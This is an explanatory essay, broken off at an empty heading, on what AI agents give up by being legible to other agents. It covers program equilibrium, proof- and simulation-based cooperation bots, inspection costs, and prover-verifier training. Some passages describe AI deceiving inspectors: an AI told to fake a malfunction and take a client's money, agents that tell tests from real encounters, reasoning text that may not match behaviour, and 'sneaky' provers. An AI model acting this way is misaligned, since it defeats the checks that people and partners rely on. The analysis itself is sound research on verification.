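# The competitive costs of legibility for AI agents

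## Legible agents, opaque agents and the question of cost

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying, negotiating, scheduling or writing code. The other party to a deal is now often another agent. Unlike people, programs can, at least in principle, inspect each other's workings before they act, so a program that lets a stranger check how it will behave may get deals that an unreadable program would not. An agent is *legible* if others can establish its relevant behaviour with the effort available to them. It is *opaque* if they cannot establish that behaviour before dealing with it. The competitive cost of legibility is what an agent gives up, compared with opaque rivals, to be legible.

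People were asking what an agent might lose by becoming legible well before today's systems existed. In 2012, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong considered the idea that an agent able to rewrite itself might make its code easier to inspect, so that other agents would trust it and cooperate with it. The commenter pointed out that not every algorithm has a more readable equivalent, and that an agent that turned itself into something very simple could then do only very simple things (the half-joking example was a regular expression, a formula for matching patterns in text). The commenter also worried that the agent would have to know how the other party will read it, and that changes that suit one reader may use up the freedom it needs to suit the next. Someone replied that an agent could limit the readable part to a small routine for cooperating, but did not address what the agent would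 lose by adding that routine.

To put a price on legibility, one needs a situation in which trust is worth a definite amount.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below in its experiments. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

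| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. If both defect, they get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Promises do not help, since a player who has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

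*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a computing version. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space while keeping their own closed.

### Games between programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formal development to Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

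A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. In Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a short program compares its own text with the other program's text, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they differ. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a game played only once, with no reputation at stake and nobody to enforce a contract.

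The same trick supports much more than cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can deliver any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, so long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 0, so there is an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. The first player then gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 2.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, but programs that read each other can clearly enforce lopsided deals as well as equal ones. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a player who faces a program that always defects can do no better than 0.

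The rules let a program read the other one in any way, sensible or not. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld explained on episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that a program may look for signs that the other is cooperative, or it may cooperate only if the fifth character of the other program is an "a". The exact-copy program, often called CliqueBot, is closer to the second kind. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies will defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does, and that a version in C++ will defect against a version in Python. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that each write their own CliqueBot and fail to cooperate only because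 the code differs.

This is the most extreme form of the 2012 commenter's second worry. An agent can meet CliqueBot's condition for cooperating only by becoming CliqueBot, which means giving up every ability that CliqueBot lacks.

### DUPOC

A better inspector would ask what the other program does and ignore how its author happened to write it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program of this sort, which they call DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". (Other papers write DupocBot, and Critch's earlier paper has essentially the same program under the name FairBot.) DUPOC reads the other program and looks for a mathematical proof that this program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search has a limit, the *proof budget* k, which is the greatest length of proof that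 DUPOC will consider:

```
DUPOC(k), given the other program's code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one of them proves "the other program cooperates with DUPOC(k)":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

DUPOC is a *conditional cooperator*, meaning that it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), the opponent does cooperate whenever DUPOC does, so no opponent can exploit DUPOC and it never gets the payoff of −1. With a large enough budget, DUPOC also cooperates with a copy of itself, which is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Two DUPOCs then form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and neither player can gain by switching programs, because getting 3 would require exploiting the other DUPOC.

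The budget matters even in trivial cases. If an opponent's entire code is an instruction to cooperate, the proof that it will cooperate is short, but still longer than ten characters. DUPOC with a budget of ten characters therefore defects against it.

### Open code and legible behaviour

An *open* agent is one whose code, weights or reasoning others may see. Open agents are not always legible, though people often conflate the two when they talk informally about transparency. Critch and colleagues note that to get cooperation from a DUPOC, an opponent must cooperate in a way that the DUPOC can verify within its bounded search. If the opponent is made of "spaghetti code", code so tangled that nobody can follow it, the DUPOC runs out of budget and defects, even if every line is public and the opponent would cooperate.

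An agent can be opaque without having tangled code. Swapping the two actions in DUPOC gives CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", which is just as short and as easy for a human to read. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, and Duclaux and colleagues proved this in their proof system for any budget the two programs share. The two programs are mirror images, so they must play opposite actions. DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates, because CUPOD would then be exploiting it. In the payoffs above, CUPOD gets −1 and DUPOC gets 3. Mathematicians reasoning from outside can prove that CUPOD will cooperate, but DUPOC cannot prove it within its budget. The same code can therefore be legible to one inspector and opaque to another.

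For AI systems, the important case is the neural network. Publishing all the weights of a large network makes it as open as a program can be, but Cooper and colleagues observe that it may still be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues makes the distinction precise by showing when what the other side sees has no strategic value. Suppose each player can always swap their program for one that takes any action they like and looks the same to the other side. Then, however much the programs see of each other, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game (leaving aside players who choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. What the other side sees therefore has strategic value only if a program that behaved differently would have looked different.

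An inspector has three broad ways to establish how an agent will behave. The first, which DUPOC uses, is *proof*. A proof holds for every case the proved statement covers, but it requires code that the inspector can reason about. The second is *simulation*, which means running the other program to see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise acts as the opponent acts against it. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation easier to carry out than proof, and it works on programs that nobody can interpret. The third way is to *read the agent's reasoning*. Many language models write out a chain of thought, the text that leads up to an answer, and another agent could read it before deciding whether to trust the model.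 This probably takes the least effort with today's systems, but it is reliable only to the extent that what a model writes matches what it then does.

### When legibility pays

The costs that the commenter raised in 2012, and some that the commenter did not, fit into a simple account. Count everything per encounter, in the payoffs of the game. G is the gain from being trusted. K is the capability an agent loses by taking a form that others can check. B is what it loses in bargaining because the other side can see, for example, the worst offer it would accept. V is the part of the cost of inspection that falls on the legible agent. Now suppose that a share q of its partners inspect it and reward what they find, and that the other partners treat it like any other agent. It gains G in a share q of its encounters and bears the costs in all of them, so legibility pays when

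$$qG > K + B + V.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a trusted agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and an untrusted one gets 0 from mutual defection, so G = 2. With invented costs of K = 0.3, B = 0.2 and V = 0.1, the total cost is 0.6, and legibility is worthwhile if more than 30% of partners inspect and reward it. If half of them do, the legible agent is 0.4 ahead per encounter, and if only a fifth do, it is 0.2 behind. Costs above 2 would outweigh the benefit even if every partner inspected.

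The threshold depends a good deal on the game. Critch's 2016 paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation has a payoff of 2 and mutual defection has a payoff of 1. That halves G, so with the same costs the legible agent needs 60% of its partners to reward it.

This simplified comparison assumes that partners who do not inspect defect, and that the legible agent, being a conditional cooperator, defects against them too, so both kinds of agent get 0 from them. If those partners trusted everyone blindly, an opaque defector would get 3 from each of them while a DUPOC would get 2, and legibility would look worse. On the other hand, G = 2 understates the gain for an agent that was going to cooperate anyway. CUPOD gets −1 against DUPOC because its cooperation is opaque, and it would gain 3 by being legible.

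B can also be negative, which makes it a benefit. For example, an agent that can show a partner it will walk away from any offer below a certain level may get better offers than one that can only say so. If B were −0.2 in the example above, the total cost would drop to 0.2 and the threshold to 10%.

The hardest term is q, because it depends on other agents' choices. Inspection takes effort, which partners will make only if they expect to meet agents worth inspecting. Where almost every agent is opaque, checking is mostly wasted and q is likely to stay low, which gives agents little reason to become legible. Where almost every agent cooperates reliably, checking can also seem wasteful, and partners who skip it save the effort until defectors turn up. The second worry from 2012 also applies here. If partners inspect in different ways, q counts only those whose method works on this agent, and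 making the agent readable to more of them may raise K.

### The open problem

Whether legible agents do well therefore depends partly on the population they belong to. In the second of their paper's ten open problems, Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve into one in which all agents reward legible cooperation.

The property of rewarding legible cooperation comes from Critch's earlier work. Roughly, an agent has it if it cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The maximum proof length is the agent's own budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, so an opponent does not fail the test merely because its program is long. (Critch calls such agents "G-fair", where G is the function that sets the allowance, not the gain G above.) Critch proved that,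 under some technical conditions, any two agents with this property cooperate with each other once their budgets are large enough, even if their code is quite different.

There is some reason to expect a DUPOC to pull a population in this direction, because it rewards only opponents whose cooperation it can verify. It also rewards agents that themselves reward legible cooperation. But a program that cooperates with everyone rewards legible cooperation too, and defectors can easily exploit a population of such programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to PrudentBot, a relative of DUPOC that defects against unconditional cooperators and so might drive them out, leaving defectors with fewer agents to exploit.

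Researchers have since studied similar populations using *replicator dynamics*, a model of selection in which types that earn more than the average grow as a share of the population. Duclaux and colleagues used small formal programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used three types of language-model agent that start in equal shares. This work rarely accounts for cost. Critch and colleagues suggest that the payoffs in a population study might include the extra proof-searching that PrudentBot has to do. But in the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, payoffs depend only on the actions, so a program that searches through an astronomical number of proofs before it cooperates earns the same 2 points as one that cooperates without inspecting its opponent.

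## How one agent checks another, and what the check costs

Inspecting another agent before dealing with it takes work and can fail. The amount of work and the failure rate depend on the inspection method and the inspected agent's design.

### No checker works on every program

No checker can take the code of any program and always report correctly whether that program will cooperate. If one existed, anybody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every yes-or-no question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

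Checkers that work on some programs are still possible, and they usually take one of two approaches. Some leave certain programs undecided, as DUPOC does when it runs out of budget and defects. Others replace the question about behaviour with an easier and stricter question about the code. Cooper and colleagues needed to know whether a program's action depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so their programs test whether the other program reads the memory that holds the numbers. A program that reads the numbers and then ignores them fails this test, although it is harmless.

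In both cases the burden falls on the inspected agent. To pass, it must behave well and also belong to the class of programs that the checker can handle.

### How two DUPOCs come to cooperate

DUPOC's protection against exploitation depends only on the soundness of its proof system, so it works at any budget. A DUPOC whose budget is too small to prove anything defects against everyone, and it needs a larger budget only to cooperate.

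Two DUPOCs with a large budget cooperate with each other. Critch and colleagues surveyed roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that both searches would run out of budget and both programs would defect. The first copy has to prove that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will cooperate, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end.

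The way out is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955 about statements that would become true if there were a proof of them. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and write □ₖ p[k] for "p[k] has a proof of at most k characters". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

$$\text{if the system proves } \big(\Box_k\, p[k] \rightarrow p[k]\big) \text{ for all large } k, \text{ then } p[k] \text{ has a proof of at most } k \text{ characters for all large } k.$$

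Here p[k] is the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". The theorem's condition is easy to prove from the code, because if a proof of p[k] of at most k characters exists, DUPOC(k) will find it and cooperate, which makes p[k] true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

The theorem may look like a trick, so here is the argument behind it for this case.

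1. Construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ has a short proof, the two DUPOCs cooperate". Sentences that refer to themselves in this way are a standard tool of logic.
2. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "Ψ has a short proof". Combining this with Ψ itself gives a somewhat longer proof that the DUPOCs cooperate.
3. If that longer proof still fits in the budget, each DUPOC finds it and cooperates. So if Ψ has a short proof, the DUPOCs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so Ψ is true.
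4. Steps 2 and 3 amount to a short proof of Ψ. By step 3, the DUPOCs cooperate.

Ψ refers to itself once, which replaces the endless chain. The argument fits within the budget k when k is large enough, because writing down the number k takes only about log k characters and so the argument barely grows with k. Step 2 is delicate because a proof that another proof is correct is longer than the original. Critch and colleagues assumed that it is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker limit for their system (a polynomial of degree 16) and showed that it suffices because the proofs in question are so much shorter than k. They checked all of this in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Step 2 took 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote.

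The theorem guarantees that some budget is large enough but doesn't give its size. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs with a cleverer search could finish on an ordinary computer, but left it as an open problem.

A version of their result also applies to agents that act partly at random. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.95, that is at least 90%.

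Self-fulfilling proofs can also work against cooperation. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. If a proof existed that both defect, they would find it and defect, so by the same theorem the proof exists. With the payoffs used earlier, two DUPOCs get 2 each and two CUPODs get 0 each. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

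### Where proof breaks down

DUPOC as written tries every possible string of characters and checks whether each is a proof. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and each additional character multiplies that number by 50. Defectors take the longest to check, because there is no proof to find and DUPOC searches until it reaches its limit. Real verification software uses rules of thumb to guide the search, and agents that agree in advance on which proof to try first could finish almost at once.

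A faster search does not help if no short proof exists, and this can happen even with an opponent that is certain to cooperate, when it cooperates because its own search for a proof failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search for proofs of up to k characters fails, there is not always a proof of that failure within the same limit. Their example is a short program that searches, within budget k, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of something false. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement "this program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer. A proof within that limit that the search failed would have supplied one, so no such proof exists either.

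CupodTrollBot, another program in the same paper, cooperates with every program except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, it finds no such proof and cooperates, whatever the budget. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove this within k characters, which means proving that a search of k characters fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it does, both programs get 2; if not, DUPOC defects and CupodTrollBot gets −1. A program that always cooperates gets 2 from DUPOC, so CupodTrollBot may lose 3 points because of one extra line that doesn't change how it treats DUPOC.

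The open question is how many characters a proof system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of n characters or fewer. Logicians know that the answer is at least some fixed positive power of n, but not whether about n characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues report their main results on the assumption that failure certificates do not fit. They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, counting each program's match with its own copy. The other nine depend on questions of this kind, and each involves DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the set that cooperate only if they find a proof.

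For any particular search that fails, there is a proof of some length that it fails. An inspector with a big enough budget could find that proof, but it may need a much bigger budget than the agent it inspects. Two agents inspecting each other cannot both have the bigger budget.

Programs of this sort are also hard for their own designers to predict. Critch and colleagues proposed DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID proved the quoted statement, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, which makes the whole statement true. The statement is therefore self-fulfilling regardless of how the opponent behaves.

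### Simulation

An inspector can avoid all this logic by running the other program. Oesterheld's simulating program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, works like this:

```
given the other program's code:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the other program against this one, and copy its action
```

When two copies meet, each simulation starts another inside it until one happens to cooperate outright. Each program above then copies the action of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. On average this takes 1/ε program runs, including the first, or 20 runs when ε = 0.05.

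A small ε therefore makes the check slow, but raising ε makes the simulating program easier to exploit. With probability ε, a program that always defects gets 3 points and the simulating program gets −1. At ε = 0.05, the simulating program loses an average of 0.05 points per encounter with a defector, whereas DUPOC loses nothing. The value of ε can be at most 2/3, because above that a defector's average of 3ε points would exceed the 2 points it would get by cooperating.

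In return, simulation requires much less of the inspected agent. Others must be able to run the agent, and it must finish, but they don't need to be able to reason about its structure. It must also act in the simulation as it would in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing. If an inspector sees a program's behaviour only on test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs, so testing deters bad behaviour only if the program cannot tell tests from real encounters.

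Simulation can also run forever when there are more than two players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every run starts up to two more, each of which starts up to two more. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the probability that the simulations ever stop is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% when ε = 0.05.

Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, solves this in some games. It works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees any defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails when the punishment must target the player who defected first. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have started it, or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. Player 1 cannot tell which of them to punish.

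Cooper and colleagues fix the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of levels of simulation, so all the branches stop together. If ε is small, the number of runs would still be infinite on average, but most are repeats. Storing and reusing each result reduces the average running time to a polynomial in 1/ε.

Agents cannot reach some cooperative outcomes without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. They proved that programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating if each program draws its own random numbers. A pirate who defects some of the time gets caught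 only some of the time. Punishing the defector takes two lawyers, but the other two pirates do not always catch the defection together.

### Do different checkers recognise each other?

The programs described so far check for cooperation in different ways. If each could recognise only its own kind, they would repeat CliqueBot's failure between kinds of program instead of individual programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether four of these programs can recognise one another.

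| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| DUPOC | It proves that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CIMCIC | It proves that if it cooperates, the opponent will too |
| PrudentBot | It proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and that the opponent is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects |
| ε-grounded Fair Bot | With probability ε regardless, and otherwise if the simulated opponent does |

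Any two of the four cooperate with each other, and each pair is a program equilibrium. The proof for DUPOC and the simulating program uses Löb's theorem again. The simulating program does whatever DUPOC does, except when it cooperates outright, so DUPOC's situation is much the same as playing against a copy of itself. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four.

PrudentBot has to tolerate a little cooperation with defectors. The simulating program cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot will defect against it if PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against defectors with probability greater than 1 − ε.

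This result is encouraging because it suggests that cooperation doesn't depend on everyone choosing the same method. But Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof search, which no actual program has. With limited budgets, DUPOC and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other and with their own copies, but PrudentBot may not. Its second condition requires a proof that the opponent defects against a defector, and if the opponent is also a prover, that means proving that the opponent's search fails. With unlimited search, PrudentBot can prove this in a stronger proof system that assumes the first is consistent. With a budget, whether it can do so depends on the open question about failure certificates. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the certificates don't fit within the budget, PrudentBot defects against DUPOC, CIMCIC and even its own copy. For programs with budgets, the hope that PrudentBot would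 drive out unconditional cooperators therefore rests partly on an unsolved problem in logic.

### The price of a check

In all of the models above, inspection costs the players nothing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds a cost for it.

In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can't rule this out, so she declines the offer and nobody gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out exactly what it will do. The AI either doesn't detect the simulation or cannot react to it.

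Let V be the price of the simulation. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, and trusts the AI only if it cooperates** | 25 − V, 25 | −V, 0 |

It isn't stable for Alice to always simulate and Bobble to always cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save V by trusting blindly, and if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would take the money. In the equilibrium with trade, both therefore act partly at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to prefer one option over another.

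Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Simulating and trusting blindly must be equally good for Alice:

$$25(1-d) - V = 25(1-d) - 100d, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{V}{100}.$$

Simulation saves Alice 100 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth 100d to her, and in equilibrium this equals its price. Now let b be the probability that she trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates, because Alice then hires it whether or not she simulates. If the AI defects, Bobble gets 150 with probability b and otherwise nothing. These are equal if b = 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. Her gain is

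$$25\left(1-\frac{V}{100}\right) - V = 25 - 1.25V.$$

This reaches zero at V = 20. At any higher price, Alice does better to walk away.

| Price of simulation (V) | The AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | No trade | No trade | 0 | 0 |

When simulation gets cheaper, Alice simulates just as often as before, because her rate depends only on what Bobble stands to gain by cheating. Bobble cheats less, which is necessary for Alice to remain indifferent. Alice gains 1.25 for each 1 off the price, while Bobble gains 25 when the price first drops below 20 and nothing from any further cut.

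So the inspected side has a strong reason to make itself checkable but, in this game, no reason to lower the cost of the check, V. If V falls from 19 to 1, Alice gains 22.5 and Bobble gains nothing. The client, or someone acting for clients, will probably be the one who pays for better inspection tools beyond the first threshold.

Bobble might still pay part of a simulation bill that would otherwise prevent the deal. Suppose the full price of simulating is 26 and Bobble refunds 7 whenever Alice simulates. Her net price is then 19, so they trade. Bobble pays the refund in 5/6 of encounters, or 5.83 on average, and keeps 19.17. In the earlier comparison of G, K, B and V, V counts only what the legible agent pays, so V would be 5.83 and G would be 25. With these payoffs, refunds would be worth paying up to a full price of nearly 50. However, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in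 *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that a client who receives money to inspect is tempted to make less than a full effort and keep the difference.

The game also determines q, the share of partners who inspect, which the earlier comparison assumed. Here q is 5/6, and it would rise if cheating became more tempting. These results apply only to the equilibrium with trade. In another equilibrium, Bobble's AI defects most of the time and Alice walks away without inspecting. At V = 7, this equilibrium holds if the AI defects at least 72% of the time, because the chance of finding a cooperator is then worth no more than the inspection cost. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so a low inspection cost makes trade possible but doesn't guarantee it.

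Part of this holds well beyond the example. Kovařík and colleagues proved that if lack of trust in the inspected agent is the only obstacle to cooperation, then, except in some games with tied payoffs, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any the game had without simulation. In other games, simulation can hurt either side or both. They also proved that the inspected side's payoff is generally constant between a finite number of threshold costs, as it is in the example when the cost is below 20.

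The paper lists several problems that its model leaves out. Bobble could hand over fake code or change the code afterwards. It may not want to reveal the AI's policy, to protect privacy or trade secrets. As AI agents become more capable, it may also be hard to keep them from telling a simulation from reality.

### Agents that act at random

In Alice's case, the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI chooses at random. If an agent has a source of random numbers that nobody else can predict, running or reading it reveals only the probabilities of its choices. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues shows that this unpredictability can make inspection worthless.

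The paper's example is a similar trust game between Alice and Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gets 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2. If she could foresee its exact action, the calculation above would give an equilibrium in which the robot defects 2% of the time, Alice gains 17.6 and Bob gains 20.

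Now suppose she can learn only the probability p that the robot will cooperate. Bob considers sending a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would serve him better. Alice would hardly turn it down over a 1% risk, and Bob would sometimes collect 100. The same reasoning leads him to lower p further. By the time she sees the result, Alice has already paid for the simulation, so she will trust the robot as long as

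$$20p - 100(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge \frac{100}{120} \approx 83.3\%.$$

Bob therefore sends a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time. Trusting it gains Alice nothing on average, so she can never recover the 2 she spent on the check. She stops simulating, which leaves Bob no reason to send anything but a defector. She then walks away, and both end up with 0. The paper proves that this kind of simulation fails in every game where the inspected agent can observe the inspector's move before choosing its own.

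Inspection becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, and the robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. After a simulation, Alice now prefers full trust only if p, the robot's probability of cooperating, is at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob does better under full trust, so he has a reason to keep p from falling below that level, and a robot that cooperates 88% of the time leaves Alice with about 5.9 before subtracting the simulation cost. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot and sometimes sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. With a simulation cost of 2, Bob sends the defector 8% of the time, and Alice gains about 3.4 and Bob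 about 17.2. Alice's gain is still far below the 17.6 she could get in the basic game if the robot were predictable.

The collapse in the basic game depends on Alice judging each robot on its merits once she has paid for the check. A client that commits to a stricter rule can do better. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which simulation is free. A sender has 3 and can keep it or send it to a recipient, in which case it doubles to 6. The recipient either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps everything. The sender's program simulates the recipient and sends the money only if the simulated recipient is fair. With one simulation, a recipient that is greedy 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, which is more than the 2 it would get by always being fair. If the program runs two independent simulations and refuses if either recipient is greedy, the same recipient averages 0.81 × 2.4 = 1.94,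 and no other rate of greed does better than always being fair. If simulation had a cost, however, the sender would pay it twice on every deal, even with recipients that are always fair.

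## What AI systems lose in capability when made checkable

DUPOC loses nothing by being legible, because it only plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A working agent also has a job to do, and being checkable may make it worse at that job. This loss is K in the earlier comparison. Researchers have measured it for an agent's answers, its reasoning text, the workings of its neural network, and its plans. Most had human overseers in mind, but several experiments used a weaker model as the reader, which is closer to one agent inspecting another.

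### Answers

An answer is checkable if it comes with an argument that lets a weaker system tell whether the answer is right. A *prover-verifier game* is one way to train a language model to give such answers. The prover writes solutions to problems, and the verifier, usually a smaller model, estimates the probability that each solution's final answer is correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, the prover adapts to the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

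The aim is a verifier that is both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that it accepts the prover's solution whenever the answer is correct, which protects the honest prover. *Soundness* means that it rejects every solution with a wrong answer, however cleverly written. This protects the verifier, much as a sound proof system protects DUPOC.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to grade-school mathematics and found that it lowered accuracy. Their prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference the *legibility tax*. If an agent earns 2 points for each job it gets right and nothing otherwise, dropping from 80% to 60% lowers its average by 0.4 points per job. K would then be 0.4, somewhat more than the invented value of 0.3 in the earlier example.

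This is likely because the prover's text has to both find the answer and persuade a small model that it is right. A method that works earns little reward if the verifier can't follow it, so training pushes the prover towards methods that are easier to follow but may fail more often.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working in a form the verifier can check, and training penalizes it if its final answer differs from the solver's. A sneaky translator writes arguments for wrong answers. It is given the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid getting it right. The verifier trains on the output of both translators, including output from earlier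 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

With the translator, the system solves one fewer problem out of 1,024. The translator never has to find an answer, so learning to write for the verifier cannot make it worse at finding answers. When the solver is wrong, the translator must argue for the wrong answer, as the sneaky translator does, and the verifier must reject it. The combined system still gets 43% of the problems wrong, and ideally the verifier rejects exactly those. Kim and Lee prove that the game reaches this ideal at equilibrium if the verifier commits to its strategy first. The game is then in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

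The experiment is small. The solver and translators are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model, and the problems are again grade-school mathematics. Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people find them easier to check. Their comparison also probably exaggerates the loss in capability, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from the solver's full working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap.

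The table also leaves out the computation needed to run the system. The solver can write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the translator up to 2,048 more, so a checkable answer may take about twice as much text to produce. Splitting the work between solver and translator seems to replace a loss of accuracy with extra computation. That is a good trade for an agent that makes valuable, infrequent decisions, but a worse one for an agent that competes on price or speed.

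### Reasoning text

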